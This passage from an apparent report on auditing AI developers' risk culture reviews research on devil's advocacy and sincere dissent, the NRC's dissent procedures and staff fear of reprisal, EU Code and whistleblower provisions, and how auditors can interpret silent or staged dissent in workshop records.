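A company worried that nobody will object can appoint someone to do so. In devil's advocacy, this critic attacks the proposal, while in dialectical inquiry the critic also argues for a rival proposal based on different assumptions. In a laboratory study, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) gave groups a business strategy problem and compared these two methods with discussion until consensus. Both methods led to better recommendations and better assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry led to the best assumptions. But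 people in the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together and to accept the decision.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using either conflict method produced significantly better work than their average member did, while consensus groups did not. Seeking consensus seems to waste some of what the members know.

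It is less clear which conflict method is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* and found that devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions, but groups using it took longer to finish their plans. People do not always dislike organised conflict. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) used a business simulation and found that participants were more satisfied with dialectical inquiry than with consensus.

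These results support appointing a critic in a hazard workshop when the alternative is to talk until everyone agrees. The critic should focus on assumptions, such as the belief that a daily check is frequent enough. An auditor should give little weight to feedback forms on which participants say they enjoyed the session, since the consensus groups in the 1986 experiment were happier with their work even though it was worse. None of these experiments tested whether a critic helps people find unprecedented hazards.

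### Sincere and role-played dissent

An appointed critic may still be a poor substitute for someone who actually disagrees. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, describes two experiments on this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the earlier one, groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All the participants favoured a low award. The messages they saw were scripted, and in some groups the script had one member argue for a high award. Some participants believed this member meant it, while others believed the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate.

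After hearing identical arguments, participants who faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides more evenly than those who faced a devil's advocate, who instead thought of more reasons to support their original view.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports the later experiment, which measured participants' solutions to a management problem. An accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every group over eight rounds. In one condition the accomplice appeared to be a sincere dissenter. In the others the accomplice was a devil's advocate whose own view was unknown, known to be the opposite, or known to match the objections. Participants produced more solutions, and more creative ones, only with the sincere dissenter. Even a devil's advocate known to believe the objections did not have this effect.

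Nemeth's account gives no sample sizes, and people typing to strangers may react differently from colleagues in a room. Her results are compatible with those of 1986, because Schweiger and his colleagues compared an appointed critic with consensus, whereas the 2001 experiment compared one with a sincere dissenter. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey reached a similar conclusion to Nemeth's in a study of 201 employees and managers. They put them into groups of three, some with a real disagreement and some without, and had some groups use devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their preference.

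A leader who learns that the security specialist doubts the daily check should therefore ask for the specialist's own opinion rather than appoint them devil's advocate. If the private ratings show no disagreement, an appointed critic is worth having. The session record should mark which objections came from an appointed critic, so that an auditor doesn't mistake them for the critic's own beliefs.

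### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's two procedures

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took part in the work on earthquake studies, has one written procedure for people who disagree with a draft document and another for people who disagree with a position the agency has already adopted.

The employees responsible for a draft have to approve it, or "concur". NRC (2020), the directive on non-concurrence, allows the draft's author, contributors, reviewers and anyone on the approval list to refuse. Contractors may not use this procedure. The employee fills in a form with reasons and alternatives, and can ask for a written evaluation. A coordinator summarises the objection and sends the summary to the employee to correct, so the agency is less likely to respond to a misstated version of it. Everyone on the approval list sees the form and can withdraw their own approval.

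A senior manager above the person who will sign the document normally approves the response to the objection. Except in rare cases, the signer has to wait for that approval before issuing the document.

The agency keeps every form, even if the employee later drops the objection, but the final document then doesn't mention the objection. An employee can also ask to be removed from the approval list instead of filing a form. The supervisor has to tell the signer about the disagreement, but the employee's name doesn't appear on the official copy. In both cases, an auditor who read only the final document would see unanimous approval.

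Under NRC (2023), employees and contractors can challenge an adopted position by filing a differing professional opinion. A panel reviews it, normally with three members, including one from a list that the filer can supply. As far as possible, the panel excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position, and it should not consider the filer's motives. The panel's report does not bind the deciding official, who is normally the head of the office that produced the disputed document. This is a weakness because the official may be defending their own office's work. Employees, but not contractors, can appeal to the agency's top staff official or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

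People who want to hide their identity can ask a manager to file for them, but the procedure does not cover fully anonymous opinions. The agency keeps case files for 30 years and lists closed cases on an internal website. In both procedures, employees can say whether they want management to consider publishing the file, but management decides whether to publish it.

A differing professional opinion can take too long to affect a decision. The agency aims to decide within 135 business days, or about 189 calendar days, and to settle an appeal within another 77 business days. The first target alone exceeds the roughly 110 days between major AI releases. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes staff opinions against letting a reactor run for up to 62 days with one of its two emergency generators out of service. Under the current target, the decision would come long after those 62 days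 had ended, although the agency can handle urgent cases faster. An AI developer would do better to copy the draft-stage procedure, because it delays the launch until the objection is answered.

### Fear of using the procedures

Despite these rules, many NRC staff have been afraid to object. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of staff who had objected. Three-quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and 25% said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. Only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, but the agency's inspector general substantiated several of the claims about reviews.

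Staff who had not objected were also wary. In *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that criticises the agency, reports that only 15% of the workforce would raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion. That figure reflects more than fear, because the agency tells staff to try an informal conversation first. The group's *Chillin' at the NRC* gives a more direct measure, reporting that nearly one-fifth of staff expected negative repercussions from using the procedure.

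In January 2018 the agency circulated a 100-page study of reprisals. According to *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018), the person who wrote the study had managed both procedures for many years. The agency cites the study as one of its reasons for revising both directives. The surveys were done before the revisions, so they don't show how staff feel now. But in June 2025, when the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) gathered former commissioners, senior leaders and staff, one of the four sessions was still about improving these procedures.

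An AI developer could copy every form and deadline in the NRC's dissent process and still have employees who are afraid to use it. The NRC knows that some of its staff are afraid because it surveyed them. A developer that has not run a similar survey may have the same problem without knowing it.

### What the EU Code and the law cover

Measure 8.3 of the EU Code requires companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". The text on the Future of Life Institute page gives seven indicators. These are examples, so an auditor can't report a breach just because one is missing. The last two columns of the table are suggestions for auditors, not part of the Code.

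| Indicator | What an auditor can check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's framework | How leaders reacted to an unwelcome objection | Speeches are easy to give |
| Staff can challenge decisions about risk | Decisions that changed, or got a reasoned reply, after a challenge | All the challenges may concern small matters |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Whether risk staff earn bonuses for launching on time | Informal pressure leaves few documents |
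| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how | Response rates and results for each team | Frightened people may not respond |
| Staff use internal channels and the company acts on reports | How long reports took and what changed | Few reports may mean few concerns or much fear |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year | The policy and the dates of the notices | People may know the policy but not trust it |
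| The company does not retaliate | Later reviews, pay and promotions of people who objected | Managers can exclude someone without writing it down |

Auditors can miss one team's concerns if they see only company-wide survey averages. If 95% of a company's 1,000 employees are comfortable raising concerns, the other 50 could include everyone who evaluates its most dangerous model. The company can publish results by team, but in a very small team this could reveal who said what. An outside survey firm could show the auditor the detailed results without giving them to managers.

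The retaliation indicator covers people who publish information about systemic risks or give it to the authorities. It does not clearly cover a specialist who loses a promotion for objecting in a pre-mortem, so an auditor would have to rely on the indicator about open challenge.

Whistleblower laws have a similar limit. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter considered existing protections too limited, and in July 2025 they asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel that allowed anonymous communication. The Commission opened a reporting tool that November. California's SB 53, as enacted, protects employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents when they report certain serious dangers or violations. It also requires large developers to give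 these employees an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on the company's response.

A disagreement about a hazard that has never occurred may involve neither a breach nor a danger specific enough to report. The operations worker may not count as a protected employee under SB 53, because managing such risks may not be part of her job. A company that wants people to object in workshops therefore has to protect them through its own policy.

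### Following an objection

The auditor first looks for the specialist's objection in the session record. An entry such as "some concern about monitoring" is too vague to answer. The entry should state the specific problem, for example that the check runs once a day and an experiment could finish in an hour. The specialist should also have had a chance to correct the entry.

Next the auditor finds out who answered the specialist's objection. It should not be the project manager, who made the claim that the specialist challenged. Under Measure 8.1, a company can meet its duties partly by putting an executive who does not run research or product development in charge of monitoring risk management. That executive, or someone on their staff, could answer the specialist. A reply that the check will now run every five minutes shows that the objection changed the plan, but a reply that "monitoring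 is in place" leaves the objection unanswered.

If the answer leaves the disagreement unresolved, the register entry should keep both views, as with the experts' estimates about retraining: "Rated moderate. One specialist rates it high because an experiment could finish between checks." If the minority view appears only in the minutes, most people who use the register won't see it. The auditor should also read later versions of the entry, because an editor who shortens it may remove the specialist's reason. Removing it is reasonable once someone has tested how long such an experiment takes, provided the register links to the result.

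Finally, the auditor interviews participants separately and asks what disagreements they did not voice. An earlier NRC review panel examined a dissent procedure this way, interviewing senior managers, people who had filed opinions, and members of the panels that judged those opinions. These groups can experience the same procedure very differently, so interviewing only managers would be a mistake.

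The auditor should also interview people who have left the company or moved off the project, choosing them from a staff list rather than accepting the company's suggestions. Former employees no longer need a good review from their manager, but they may bear a grudge, own shares in the company or have signed an agreement not to criticise it. The auditor should ask the company to waive any such agreement in writing, and ask former employees for details that someone else can confirm, such as the date of a meeting or the name of a document.

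### What silence shows

Suppose the record of the pre-mortem contains no dissent at all. The auditor assumes that such a record has a probability of 0.8 if the company suppresses dissent and 0.2 if people can speak openly. Before reading the record, the auditor thought there was a 30% chance of suppression. The chance is now:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

That is a good reason to hold interviews, but it isn't a finding, because there is still a 37% chance that people could speak openly. The result also depends heavily on the auditor's guess about how often open sessions leave no dissent in the record.

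| Silent records under suppression | Silent records under openness | Chance of suppression after a silent record |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 63% |
| 80% | 40% | 46% |
| 80% | 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 80% | 30% |

In the last row, the auditor can't infer anything from a lack of recorded dissent. This could happen if the minute-taker never writes down who disagreed. The auditor should therefore find out how the company takes minutes before drawing any conclusion from them.

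A record without objections is weaker evidence of suppression when the group is smaller. If twelve people act independently, the original rates imply that each has about a 13% chance of leaving a recorded objection in an open session and about a 2% chance under suppression. With the same individual chances, a group of four would record no objections 58% of the time in an open session and 93% of the time under suppression. If four people record no objections, the chance of suppression would then rise only from 30% to about 40%.

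Three silent sessions in a row would raise the chance to 96% if they were independent. But if the same leader ran all three and the same person took the minutes, they may be little more informative than one.

### Staged dissent

Companies that know auditors are suspicious of records without dissent can arrange for someone to object. Suppose that companies that suppress dissent add a staged objection to half of the records that would otherwise contain none. Without staging, an auditor who found dissent in a record would lower the estimated probability of suppression from 30% to about 10%. With staging, the auditor would lower it only to about 24%, so recorded dissent would be weak evidence of openness.

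Auditors can make it less attractive to stage dissent by not asking for a quota of objections. A session without dissent should be acceptable if the private ratings were close and people confirm in separate interviews that they agreed. Auditors can also give more weight to what an objection led to than to the fact that someone made it. A company can write "one participant questioned the monitoring" in a few seconds, but few would accept the expense of delaying a launch by two weeks to change the monitoring just to impress an auditor.

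The auditor should ask further questions if the same person objects in every session, always about something minor, and accepts the first reply. The same applies if an objection appears in the minutes but not on anyone's sheet or in anyone's memory. Neither pattern proves that the dissent was staged, since some people do object to everything and others think of an objection only during the discussion. The auditor can ask the supposed dissenter to explain the objection and say what would have settled it. Someone who meant the objection can usually answer, and may still be annoyed about the reply they got.

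A company can openly appoint a critic without staging dissent, provided the record identifies the critic's role. The practice becomes deceptive when the company presents the assigned criticism as sincere. It may also backfire if colleagues know the criticism was assigned, because Nemeth's participants responded to a devil's advocate by thinking of more reasons why their own views were right.
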